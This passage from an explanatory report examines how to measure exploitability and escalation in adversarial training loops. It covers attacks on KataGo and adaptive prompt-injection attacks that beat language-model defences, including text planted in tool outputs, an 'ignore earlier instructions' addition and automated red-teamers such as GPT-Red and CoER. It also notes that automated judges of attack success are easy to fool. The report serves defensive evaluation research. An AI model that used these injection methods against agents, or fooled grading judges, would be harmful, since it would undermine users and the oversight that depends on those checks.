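The average strategy still converges. A player's *regret* is how much more the player would have earned per unit of time by always playing the best single move in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time. Adding the two players' regrets gives an upper limit on the NashConv of their average strategies. For rock-paper-scissors with a common penalty based on entropy, the limit is about 2.2 divided by the elapsed time, or 0.022 at time 100.

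If no equilibrium uses every move, the players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the players would drop it and then cycle as before. Play settles completely only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always makes the same move.

The theorem assumes continuous time and exact knowledge of what every move would have earned. Neural networks learn in discrete steps from samples, so the theorem doesn't prove that a particular training run will cycle. But it shows that the current agent can remain exploitable even when the learning method works as designed.

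Other methods have *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the current strategy itself approaches equilibrium. The toy loop that halved its distance from the equal mixture each round did this, and its exploitability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. One approach penalizes players for straying from a reference strategy, which damps the cycling. Once play settles, the method moves the reference to the new point and repeats. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* mentions work by Julien Perolat and colleagues that scaled regularization methods to Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go.

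*ApproxED* (2023) instead trains agents to minimise an estimate of their own exploitability, using learned best responses. It outperformed earlier methods, which often cycled or diverged, on a range of games with continuous choices. But evaluators need to check agents trained this way with a different attacker, because the agents may have learned to resist only the one they trained against.

With a last-iterate method, the exploitability of both the current agent and the average agent should fall. If only the average agent's exploitability falls, the loop is probably cycling around an equilibrium. If neither falls, the agents may be missing important strategies.

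### Training an attacker

Finding an exact best response requires going through every situation the game can produce. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for a simple form of two-player Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, compared with about 10^170 for Go.

One way to estimate how easily the agent can be beaten is to freeze it and train an attacker against it. Because the agent no longer changes, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker also plans ahead, using the frozen agent's policy to predict its replies. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

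Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two games small enough for them to compute NashConv exactly. The attackers found between 86% and almost 100% of the true value. In Leduc poker, one trained agent lost only 0.72 points per game to a near-equilibrium player, although a best response would have won about 2.4. An equilibrium player avoids being exploited but doesn't target its opponent's mistakes, just as the equal mixture only breaks even against "always rock". Testing an agent against a strong opponent can therefore underestimate how much an attacker would win.

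In a larger poker game, the trained attacker found only 69% of the NashConv against a simple program that always calls, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99%. Against a random player, the trained attacker found 99% and the older method 65%. Evaluators can run several kinds of attacker and keep the highest result, which is still a valid lower bound on the NashConv.

A failed attack can mean that the agent is strong or that the attacker is weak. Timbers and colleagues attacked several checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style chess program they had trained. The attacker beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps but failed against those from 100,000 steps or later. Yet even with its full search, the program couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5, so it was clearly beatable. Timbers and colleagues think that the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, which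 would be a case of disengagement in the measurement itself.

The lower bound is also only as reliable as the scoring. In Go, the attacker learned to beat a strong program regularly by exploiting how computer rules count stones at the end of the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the program. Whether such a win reveals a weakness depends on which rules the program will be used under.

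### How much the attack costs

Exploitability alone is a crude measure in games like chess and Go, where perfect play would give the same result every time. A strong chess program with one losing line of play and a program that always resigns can both lose every game to a best response. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training the attacker needs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games without using more compute per move than the agent. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on this amount, because another attack might need less. Repeating the agent's own training would produce a player that wins about half the games, so reaching a 50% win rate should never take more compute than training the agent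 did. An attack that needs only a few percent of that compute exploits a specific weakness.

A budget curve plots the attacker's win rate against the compute it has used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final win rate underestimates how exploitable the agent is. A flat curve near zero suggests that the agent is robust, but the attacker may just be stuck. Comparing curves for attackers with different starting points helps to tell which. If each new checkpoint takes more compute to beat, the agent is getting harder to exploit, even if every attack eventually succeeds.

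### The attacks on KataGo

The most thorough test of these ideas used the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained attackers against frozen copies of it. The attackers could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. They trained first against early checkpoints that did no search, then against later ones that searched more.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer Go rules. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then prohibited such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

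They trained a second attacker against this patched version. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It beat the unpatched KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. If exploitability is the attacker's win rate minus the 50% expected in an even match, KataGo's was at least 47 points out of a possible 50. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

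This attacker beats KataGo but plays poorly in general and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats human professionals, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top hypothesis predicts few such cycles among very strong players, but the attacker isn't strong and wins only because it specialises in beating KataGo. Self-play had not discovered this specialist, so comparing KataGo's own checkpoints would not have revealed the cycle.

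Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so the weakness wasn't limited to KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. Later versions of KataGo had more than twice as much of this defensive training, and Tseng and colleagues trained attackers that beat them too.

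Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once its win rate levelled off, they froze KataGo and trained the attacker until it won most games or reached a compute limit.

They also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

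| Defence | Attacker | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (June 2022) | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, 5 months | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Ring positions, 1 year | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, 1 year | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
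| Ring positions, 1 year | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, 1.4 years | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, 1.4 years | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Attacker from round nine | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Attacker from round nine | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separate attacker, early starting point | 512 | 81% | 5% |
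| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separate attacker, later starting point | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and the rules then barred it from recapturing. All the others used some version of the ring.

The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. The original attacker used 2,223 GPU-days of computing time, while the attacker from round nine used 7,337 and won fewer games. The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, since the original undefended network beat the final version 66% of the time. The transformer's 467% mostly reflects how little training the transformer had, so it offers little reassurance. The attacker was already trained, and adapting it took less compute than training the transformer.

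After nine rounds, an attacker trained outside the loop beat the final defender 81% of the time, using a twentieth of the defender's compute. The cross-play matrix was misleading because it showed historical progress on both sides. With a moderate amount of search, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers did much better against older defenders than old attackers did against newer ones.

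They also show why a failed attack proves little. That outside attacker stalled at a 4% win rate when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker from round nine won 59% at the same setting, with about five times the compute. The first result therefore didn't show that search had fixed the problem. Some earlier attackers in the loop had also done poorly against their own defenders. Tseng and colleagues blame the attackers' training, because the ninth attacker could beat every one of those defenders.

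Human players can easily defend against all the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring first. KataGo learned to handle the versions it trained on but generalised poorly to others. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might still work. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues report a more promising result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games by the original ring attacker, the network reduced their measure of the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, this was a known attack, and KataGo's earlier defences also passed tests against known attacks. The result would be much stronger if it held up against an attacker trained against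 the new network.

The same thing happened when *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks on the main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

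### Language-model defences against attackers that adapt

Researchers have often tested defences for language models against only a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some aimed to stop users from obtaining harmful content, and others to stop prompt injection. The attackers tried attacks, scored the results and adjusted, using reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, gradients or the ingenuity of over 500 human participants.

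| Defence | Approach | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions or markers | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

Most of the other defences also failed over 90% of the time. PIGuard, which filters suspicious text before the model reads it, failed less often, at 71%. These failure rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

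The attackers' knowledge and skill made a large difference. Against MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the check worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, so an evaluation using only automated search would have made the same systems look much harder to beat.

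Automated scoring can also inflate the attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models that judge whether an attack worked are easy to fool, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. Without such checks, the measured rate may not be a lower bound on how often the agent can be beaten.

Most of these defences didn't come from a continuing adversarial training loop, so their failure doesn't show that such loops are useless. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it kept searching for new attacks, and only against the types of attack it searched for. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives some evidence that this carries over to language models. Its model, which learned by playing against an attacking model, resisted three published adaptive attack methods much better than the comparison models.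 But the attacks ran at their default settings, and Nasr and colleagues mainly complain that generic attacks with small budgets make defences look better than they are. A more demanding test would give a trained attacker, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, a large budget and full knowledge of the defence.

Exploitability can also fall because a defence restricts what an attacker can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites prompt injections to get past the defence in use, and it can repeat the process after every update. The two defences that held up best limit where an AI agent may get the details of an action, such as the recipient of an email. They don't depend on recognising malicious text, so better wording alone is less likely to help the attacker. When developers add such a restriction during a run, a drop in exploitability reflects the restriction as well as any learning.

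### When new strategies keep appearing

Exploitability is always relative to a set of possible opponents. In rock-paper-scissors that set is complete, but in an open-ended loop evaluators can test only the strategies they know or can find.

Exploitability can fail to reveal escalation, as it does in the number game, where the higher number wins. Each new player ties with its counterpart and beats all the older ones, so its exploitability within the known set is zero in every round, which looks like convergence. Against all possible numbers, a best response always wins, because there is always a higher number. Both values stay constant from round to round, although the loop is escalating without limit.

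In a more realistic loop, defenders might learn to block ten known attacks while attackers find two new ones every round. The success rate of the original ten would fall steadily to zero. Adding the new attacks keeps the test set up to date, but evaluators should run the old set alongside the updated one, as they would when changing a rating baseline.

Training a fresh attacker against each checkpoint, always with the same method and budget, gives better evidence. If these attackers succeed less often over time, the agent is becoming harder to exploit at that budget. It also helps to record the kind of strategy each successful attacker uses. Most of those that beat KataGo used variations on the ring, but Tseng and colleagues found a new kind, the gift attack, that beat a version already trained against rings for a year. Finding mostly variations on one strategy therefore doesn't establish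 that few other weaknesses remain.

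## What have these measurements shown in loops built on language models?

In published measurements, loops built on language models have either escalated at a falling rate or stalled. None of the loops described here has shown gains that lead to larger gains. Most of the results date from 2026, and few of these loops have had more than one or two of the tests described so far.

### Escalation at a falling rate

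The Core War loop has the most complete record. Kumar and colleagues ran it 96 times, each time against a different human-written starting program. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and edited the code. They measured three properties of each round's winner:

- Its *generality* is the share of 317 unseen human-written programs that it defeats or ties in one-on-one battles.
- Its *phenotype*, or behaviour, is the list of its scores against those 317 opponents.
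- Its *genotype* is a text embedding of its code, meaning a list of numbers that represents the content of the code.

The programs' average generality rose over the rounds. Their behaviour within each run tended to change less from one round to the next, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike. But the variety of code across runs stayed roughly constant.

Measured against these unchanging opponents, the loop was escalating, although its behaviour was also converging. Both are possible on a logarithmic curve, where each doubling of the number of rounds has the same effect. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points of generality, the gain is about 17 points from round 1 to round 10, 5 points from round 10 to round 20, and about 12 points from round 20 to round 100.

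By the same arithmetic, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds. Suppose behaviour changes by 10 units in the first round, and the change per round shrinks by 1 unit each time the number of rounds doubles. The change reaches zero after ten doublings, in round 1,024. If it shrinks by only half a unit per doubling, it takes twenty doublings, or about a million rounds.

These extrapolations are rough because ten rounds cover little more than three doublings, and 20 rounds little more than four, which is too few to distinguish logarithmic growth from a curve that levels off. Generality also can't exceed 100%, and one of the evolved programs already defeats or ties 84.5% of the human-written ones, so this baseline may be too weak to measure further improvement in a longer run.

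The growing history of opponents partly explains the slowing within a run, but not why separate runs came to behave alike. Kumar and colleagues call this similarity largely unexpected and suggest that the runs tend toward a single general-purpose strategy. The tendency is weak and shows up only in averages over many runs. All 96 runs also used the same language model, so they may have converged partly on the kind of program that this model tends to write. The variety of code stayed constant, which is some evidence against that explanation. A simple linear model could predict generality from the code embeddings moderately well, explaining 46% of the variance, so the embeddings do capture something about how a program performs.

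Loops in which each new program faced the full history of winners had 77% fewer three-way cycles than loops in which it faced only the latest winner. Average generality rose in both, so the loop with only the latest winner as an opponent was escalating even though many of its programs beat each other in circles. But the 77% compares raw counts, so the longer history might just have removed false cycles by making the programs less equal in strength.

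### Attack success that dips and recovers

Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics of GPT-Red's training method in smaller, controlled runs. The tasks tested whether a defender would keep following a developer's instructions when the attacker's text contradicted them. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered during training. Wallace and colleagues link the dips to the defender learning to resist the current kind of attack, after which the attacker moved to a new one. Simple attacks appeared early and more elaborate ones later.

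Dips and recoveries fit cycling as well as escalation, because an attacker can recover by returning to an old trick that the defender no longer resists. The cross-play matrix helps to separate the two, and in it later attacker checkpoints were nearly always better than earlier ones against every defender checkpoint. Cycling should have made some later attacker checkpoints clearly worse than earlier ones against some of the defenders. The defender's resistance on held-out tests also rose almost steadily, faster and further than when a frozen model supplied the attacks.

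This is good evidence that both sides made historical progress in these runs. But the matrix covers only one type of task and only opponents from the same training process. KataGo's matrix also showed progress on both sides while a serious weakness remained.

There is some outside evidence for the full-scale attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues gave it scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios than human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and in more than GPT-5.5 did with the same tools. GPT-Red started training from GPT-5.5's weights, so its lead over GPT-5.5 measures what the training added.

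### A defender that improved while its reward fell

A run from September 2026 shows how misleading the scores inside a loop can be. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender that both started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The defender uses software tools for tasks such as banking and shopping. The attacker plants text in the tools' output and can try again later in the same task, after seeing how the defender reacted.

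The defender improved during the run, but the attacker improved more. A frozen attacker succeeded 41.3% of the time against the defender before training and 25.8% of the time after it. Inside the loop, the attack success rate rose from 29.3% in the first quarter of the run to 39.9% in the last, and the defender's average reward fell from 0.302 to 0.186. From these in-loop figures alone, the defender would have appeared to be getting worse.

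The attacker also improved against a frozen opponent, the untrained defender. Its success rate was 38.8% before any training, 49.6% after it practised on examples of successful attacks, and 65.7% after the two sides trained together.

CoER's training schedule also provides a comparison with the past at little extra cost. In 40% of the attacked episodes, the current attacker meets the current defender. In 25%, a saved attacker meets the current defender, and in another 25%, the current attacker meets a saved defender. The remaining 10% use fixed attack templates. Two subtractions then show how far each side has moved beyond its own saved versions:

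attacker's lead = current attacker's success against the current defender − saved attackers' success against the current defender

defender's lead = current attacker's success against saved defenders − current attacker's success against the current defender

| | First third of the run | Last third of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's lead over its saved versions | −1.77 points | +7.62 points |
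| Defender's lead over its saved versions | +5.52 points | +4.33 points |

By the end, both sides were outperforming their earlier saved versions. The attacker's lead was also rising, but this may not indicate acceleration. Zhang and colleagues warn that these training records don't measure strength against fixed opponents, because tasks and opponents kept changing.

One reason for caution is that the saved attackers were all recent early in the run, but some could be much older later. The loop kept up to four saved versions per side in play, considered replacing them every 20 updates and favoured those that had earned high rewards. If the saved attackers got older, an attacker improving at a constant rate would show a growing lead over them. Comparing each checkpoint with the one from exactly 50 updates earlier, on the same tasks, would remove this effect.

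Training against saved versions seems to have helped the attacker more than the defender. The finished attacker succeeded against the untrained defender 65.7% of the time with saved versions and 57.4% without them. Attacks on the finished defender succeeded 26.4% of the time with saved versions and 28.5% without them. Each method was trained only once, so the small difference for the defender may not be reliable.

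### A low success rate against which attacker?

Zhang and colleagues then took the defender out of the loop and trained it on 5,760 examples of two stronger models completing tasks safely, most recorded while the loop's saved attackers were attacking. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 0.2%.

This drop doesn't show that the loop converged, because the attackers had stopped learning by then and the demonstrations came from models outside the loop. Training the two sides together still contributed to the drop. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to a defender that had never been in the loop, attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time.

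The 0.2% also depends heavily on the attacker, which in that test came from the same loop that had supplied the attacks for the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also tested their defenders on two public benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentLAB. InjecAgent uses fixed attacks, here with an added instruction to ignore earlier instructions. In AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could rewrite a failed attack once.

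| Attacks | Untrained defender | After training in the loop | After the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the CoER loop | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| Fixed attacks (InjecAgent) | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (AgentLAB) | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

Against attacks from GPT-5.4, the demonstrations changed the attack success rate by only 1.7 points, about one standard error, while training in the loop more than halved it. The demonstrations therefore did little against an attacker from outside the loop, although they looked decisive against the loop's own attacker. They did raise the share of tasks that the defender completed safely from 70% to 77%. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their attackers, so the attacker may not explain the whole discrepancy.

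The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the attackers get. Zhang and colleagues had four saved attackers make two attempts each at 1,187 cases. A single attempt per case succeeded in 0.25% of the cases, while at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 4.97%.

They also tried to estimate exploitability by freezing the final defender and continuing to train an attacker from the loop. Its success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% and then fell back. This is a better test than using only old attackers, but the new attacker had very little to learn from because every failed attack in the correct format earned the same small reward of 0.05, and almost all of its attempts fell into that group. Tseng and colleagues' stalled attack on KataGo is also a reason not to treat such a failure as strong evidence that the defender is hard to exploit. An attacker with a different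 starting point, or one trained first against weaker versions of the defender, might do better.

Similar questions apply to the low success rate against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. In one held-out exercise, based on the same public competition as before, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues ran the same exercise on earlier models back to GPT-5.3, and the success rate fell with each new model.

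The test was harder for GPT-5.6 than a replay of old attacks, because GPT-Red could query the model and revise its drafts. It also left out the protections used in real products, which would probably lower the rate further. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The 4% is at best a lower bound, because an attacker trained on GPT-5.6 itself might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

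It is also one of the more favourable results. Wallace and colleagues kept the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, then tested GPT-5.6 on them and on unfamiliar datasets and an unfamiliar type of task. Its success rate on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Grading errors and ambiguous cases explain some of the failures, but these figures don't show how many.

### What the flywheel claim would need

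Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to give the next attacker a better learning signal, and that attacker's attacks to make the next model more robust. They call this a "flywheel". The term could mean runaway escalation or just continued progress, which is a weaker claim and easier to support.

The results so far cover one direction. They show that stronger attackers help to produce more robust defenders. The other half of the claim is that training against a more robust defender produces a stronger attacker than training against a weaker one would. A direct test would go like this:

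1. Start two attackers from the same model.
2. Train one against GPT-5.6 and the other against older models, with the same compute.
3. Test both on a third group of frozen defenders that neither attacker has met.
4. Repeat with the next generation and compare the size of the gains.

Starting from the same model matters because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and a later attacker will probably begin as a more capable model, which would make it a better attacker even if it learned nothing from training against robust defenders. Matching the compute matters because OpenAI increased compute for successive versions of its attacker, so some of a rising trend across generations could come from the added compute rather than the loop.

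A very robust defender might even provide a worse signal. Suppose an attacker makes eight independent attempts at each scenario and each has a 4% chance of success. All eight would fail in 72% of scenarios, which brings the loop close to disengagement. GPT-Red gets feedback on its failed drafts, which may reduce the problem. Training against a mixture of strong and weak defenders would also reduce it, but part of the learning signal would then come from the weak defenders.

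### Loops that run out of variety

A loop can also stall because one side keeps producing the same kind of output, which researchers call *diversity collapse*. In early experiments for GPT-Red, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to look for weaknesses specific to each one.

To see whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks that beat each defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor at least some of them to particular defenders instead of relying on one universal trick. This test has the advantage of comparing what attacks do rather than how they are worded.

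The wording of the problems was a poor guide to the state of R-Zero, a loop that trains language models on mathematics. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop's design and reproduces its stall. One model writes problems and another, which starts as an identical copy, solves them. In the paper's version, the solver answers each problem ten times. The writer earns the highest reward if half of the answers agree with the most common one, and nothing if fewer than 30% or more than 70% do. It also loses reward for near-duplicate questions in the same batch.

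The solver's average score on the questions should have stayed near 50%. Between the first and second iterations, it rose from 50% to 86% for models with four billion parameters and from 71% to 92% for models with eight billion. By the fifth and last iteration, only 11.8% of the smaller writer's questions and 6.4% of the larger writer's fell within the useful range of difficulty. Most of the questions had become too easy for the solver to learn from, so the loop was close to disengagement.

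Dineen and colleagues tracked the variety of the questions with several measures:

| Measure | What it measures | Result in the ordinary loop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Overlap in wording between questions | Flat throughout |
| Novelty rate | Share of questions that differ in meaning from all those in earlier iterations | Flat throughout |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct types of question | Stopped changing after iteration 2 |
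| Policy entropy | How unpredictable the writer's choice of words is | Stopped changing after iteration 2 |
| Epiplexity | How much learnable structure the questions contain | Stopped changing after iteration 2 |

Someone who monitored only the first two measures would have seen no change. They were still useful for comparing loops. In a modified loop with more variety, overlap in wording was about half as high and the novelty rate was 1.5 to 2 times higher. Only this comparison made it clear that the measures in the ordinary loop had stayed flat at a poor level.

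The modification, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the writer's tokens (words and pieces of words) for each batch of questions, so the writer can't keep relying on the same phrases. With 25% blocked, the Vendi score was about 15 question types higher and epiplexity was about 35% higher.

More variety didn't always mean more progress. These are the solvers' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations:

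| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary loop | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The ordinary loop raised the larger model's score by only half a point, while blocking 25% of tokens raised it by nearly five. Blocking 25% also increased variety on the smaller model, but the solver ended up worse than it did with the ordinary loop. A diversity measure can therefore reveal one cause of a stall, but the solver still needs to be tested against a fixed baseline.

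Another cause was that the writer's own answers got worse. In the first iteration, 56 to 81% of them were correct, depending on the set-up. By the last, 32 to 39% were, with or without dropout. The reward doesn't distinguish hard questions from badly posed ones, since both lead the solver to give inconsistent answers.

Dineen and colleagues also ran a test similar to playing a checkpoint against an outside opponent. They trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on the larger writer's questions from the last iteration, keeping only those whose answers an external model confirmed. The fresh model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with questions from the ordinary loop, and to 41.3 with questions from the loop with dropout. So a model that hadn't seen the questions before could learn even from the narrow set. The stall was specific to the pair of models in the loop,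 at least for the minority of questions with confirmed answers.

### Keeping both sides in the contest

Other designs try to prevent a stall through the rewards. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, keep the mathematics problems fixed and have one model play both roles. As the adversary, it writes a misleading hint. As the reasoner, it tries to solve the problem with and without that hint. The adversary's reward is

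success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

If the reasoner gets 7 of 8 answers right without the hint and 3 of 8 with it, the adversary's reward is 0.5. If the reasoner gets only 1 of 8 right without the hint, the reward can be at most 0.125, so the adversary gains little by targeting problems that are already too hard. If the reasoner gets all 8 right with and without the hint, the reward is zero and the system drops the example from that update. According to Zhang and colleagues, this keeps either role from dominating the other.

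The reward prevents large updates from one-sided contests, but it can't make those contests competitive, so the system retires a problem once the reasoner solves it every time, both with and without hints. In a run with 6,853 problems, it had retired 1,339 by step 50, 2,713 by step 100 and 3,531 by step 206. That is about 27 per step for the first 100 steps and 8 per step after that.

The slowdown has at least two possible explanations. The remaining problems may be harder, or the adversary may have become better at misleading the reasoner. Having the adversary from step 50 write hints for the problems that remain at step 200 would help distinguish the two. If its hints failed but the current adversary's hints worked, the adversary would have improved. Testing the reasoner on retired problems with hints from a newer adversary would show whether it had mastered them or had only faced a weak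 adversary. Zhang and colleagues did retest the retired problems without hints, and the reasoner answered correctly 98.9% of the time.

The four-billion-parameter reasoner's average on seven outside mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.8 to 58.0, while two ordinary reinforcement learning methods with the same training budget reached 52.1 and 53.7. Hints written in advance, either by the same model or by Google's stronger Gemini 3 Flash, helped less than hints from an adversary that kept learning, which suggests that the adversary's continued learning contributed to the gain. The trained adversary's hints also worked against other models, cutting the accuracy of leading OpenAI and Google models by roughly 4 to 5 points.

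Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, add a third role, the judge. A single three-billion-parameter model proposes questions, answers them and judges both. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver does badly, but two thirds of its reward depends on the judge's opinion of the question and on correct formatting. A question enters the training pool only if the judge rates its quality at least 0.7 out of 1. Chen and colleagues intend this filter to keep the questions from deteriorating over a long run, and they report an average improvement of 4.54% on outside benchmarks.

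The judge makes the scores inside this loop harder to interpret than usual. All three roles share the same weights, so the judge changes whenever the solver or proposer learns. It is rewarded only for giving its score in the right format, not for scoring correctly. A rising score could therefore mean better answers or a more lenient judge. Evaluators could tell these apart by having a frozen copy of the original judge rescore answers from throughout the run. The benchmark gain is more reliable evidence, but comparing only the first and last models doesn't show whether progress was speeding up, slowing down or already over.

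### Tests that are still missing

GPT-Red's and CoER's developers don't report training a new attacker from scratch against the final defender, which would be the strongest available test of exploitability. Kumar and colleagues don't report the equivalent for Core War either, although their first round already uses the necessary procedure, making 1,000 attempts to find a program that beats one fixed opponent. Running the same search against every round's winner would show whether later winners are harder to beat in 1,000 attempts.

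Another gap is that Wallace and colleagues and the CoER team don't report any measure of nontransitivity, though Kumar and colleagues count cycles. In CoER's matrix of six attackers and six defenders, the ranking of the attackers depends on the defender, which hints at nontransitivity. But the number of attempts in each cell is unavailable, so outsiders can't check whether chance explains the changes in rank.

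In loops where one model writes questions for another, a cross-play matrix would take little compute. R-Zero's five iterations produce five sets of questions and five solvers, so testing every solver on every set takes 25 pairings. If later solvers did better on every set, the solver would be making historical progress. The question writer would not be making such progress if early solvers scored at least as well on the later questions as on the first ones.

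Repeated runs are even rarer. CoER's main results come from one training run, and its three evaluation seeds show how much the test results vary, but not how much a second training run would differ. GPT-Red's full-scale training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models, which is too much to repeat casually. Without repeated runs, a study can miss the kind of convergence between runs found in the Core War experiments, which appeared only in averages over many runs.

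## Do trends in compute and effort show whether escalation feeds on itself?

A loop can escalate for as long as its developers keep paying for more training, but the escalation feeds on itself only if each gain makes later gains larger. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to compare progress with the compute, money and working time used to achieve it.

### Three trends

Charts of "AI compute" or "attack effort" can show any of three quantities:

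- *Total resources* are what the developers spend in each round.
- *The cost of a fixed result* is what it takes to reach a given standard, such as beating a frozen opponent half the time.
- *Gain per unit of resources* is how much strength each extra GPU-hour adds.

Here are three invented loops. All start with a rating of 1500 against frozen opponents.

| Round | Circling loop: GPU-hours | Rating | Paid-for loop: GPU-hours | Rating | Compounding loop: GPU-hours | Rating |
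|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1500 | 100 | 1550 | 100 | 1510 |
| 2 | 200 | 1500 | 200 | 1600 | 100 | 1522 |
| 3 | 400 | 1500 | 400 | 1650 | 100 | 1536 |
| 4 | 800 | 1500 | 800 | 1700 | 100 | 1554 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1500 | 1,600 | 1750 | 100 | 1574 |

In the circling loop, compute doubles every round but neither side gets stronger. For example, if Ann and Bob, the rock-paper-scissors players, searched twice as long for each new answer to the other's latest move, their compute would grow exponentially while they kept cycling through the same three moves.

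The paid-for loop gains 50 points a round, but its gain per 100 GPU-hours falls from 50 points to about 3, so it would slow down as soon as the budget stopped growing. The compounding loop has gained only 74 points after five rounds, but it is the only one of the three whose escalation feeds on itself, because its gains grow by 20% a round on an unchanged budget.

### What compute buys attackers and defenders

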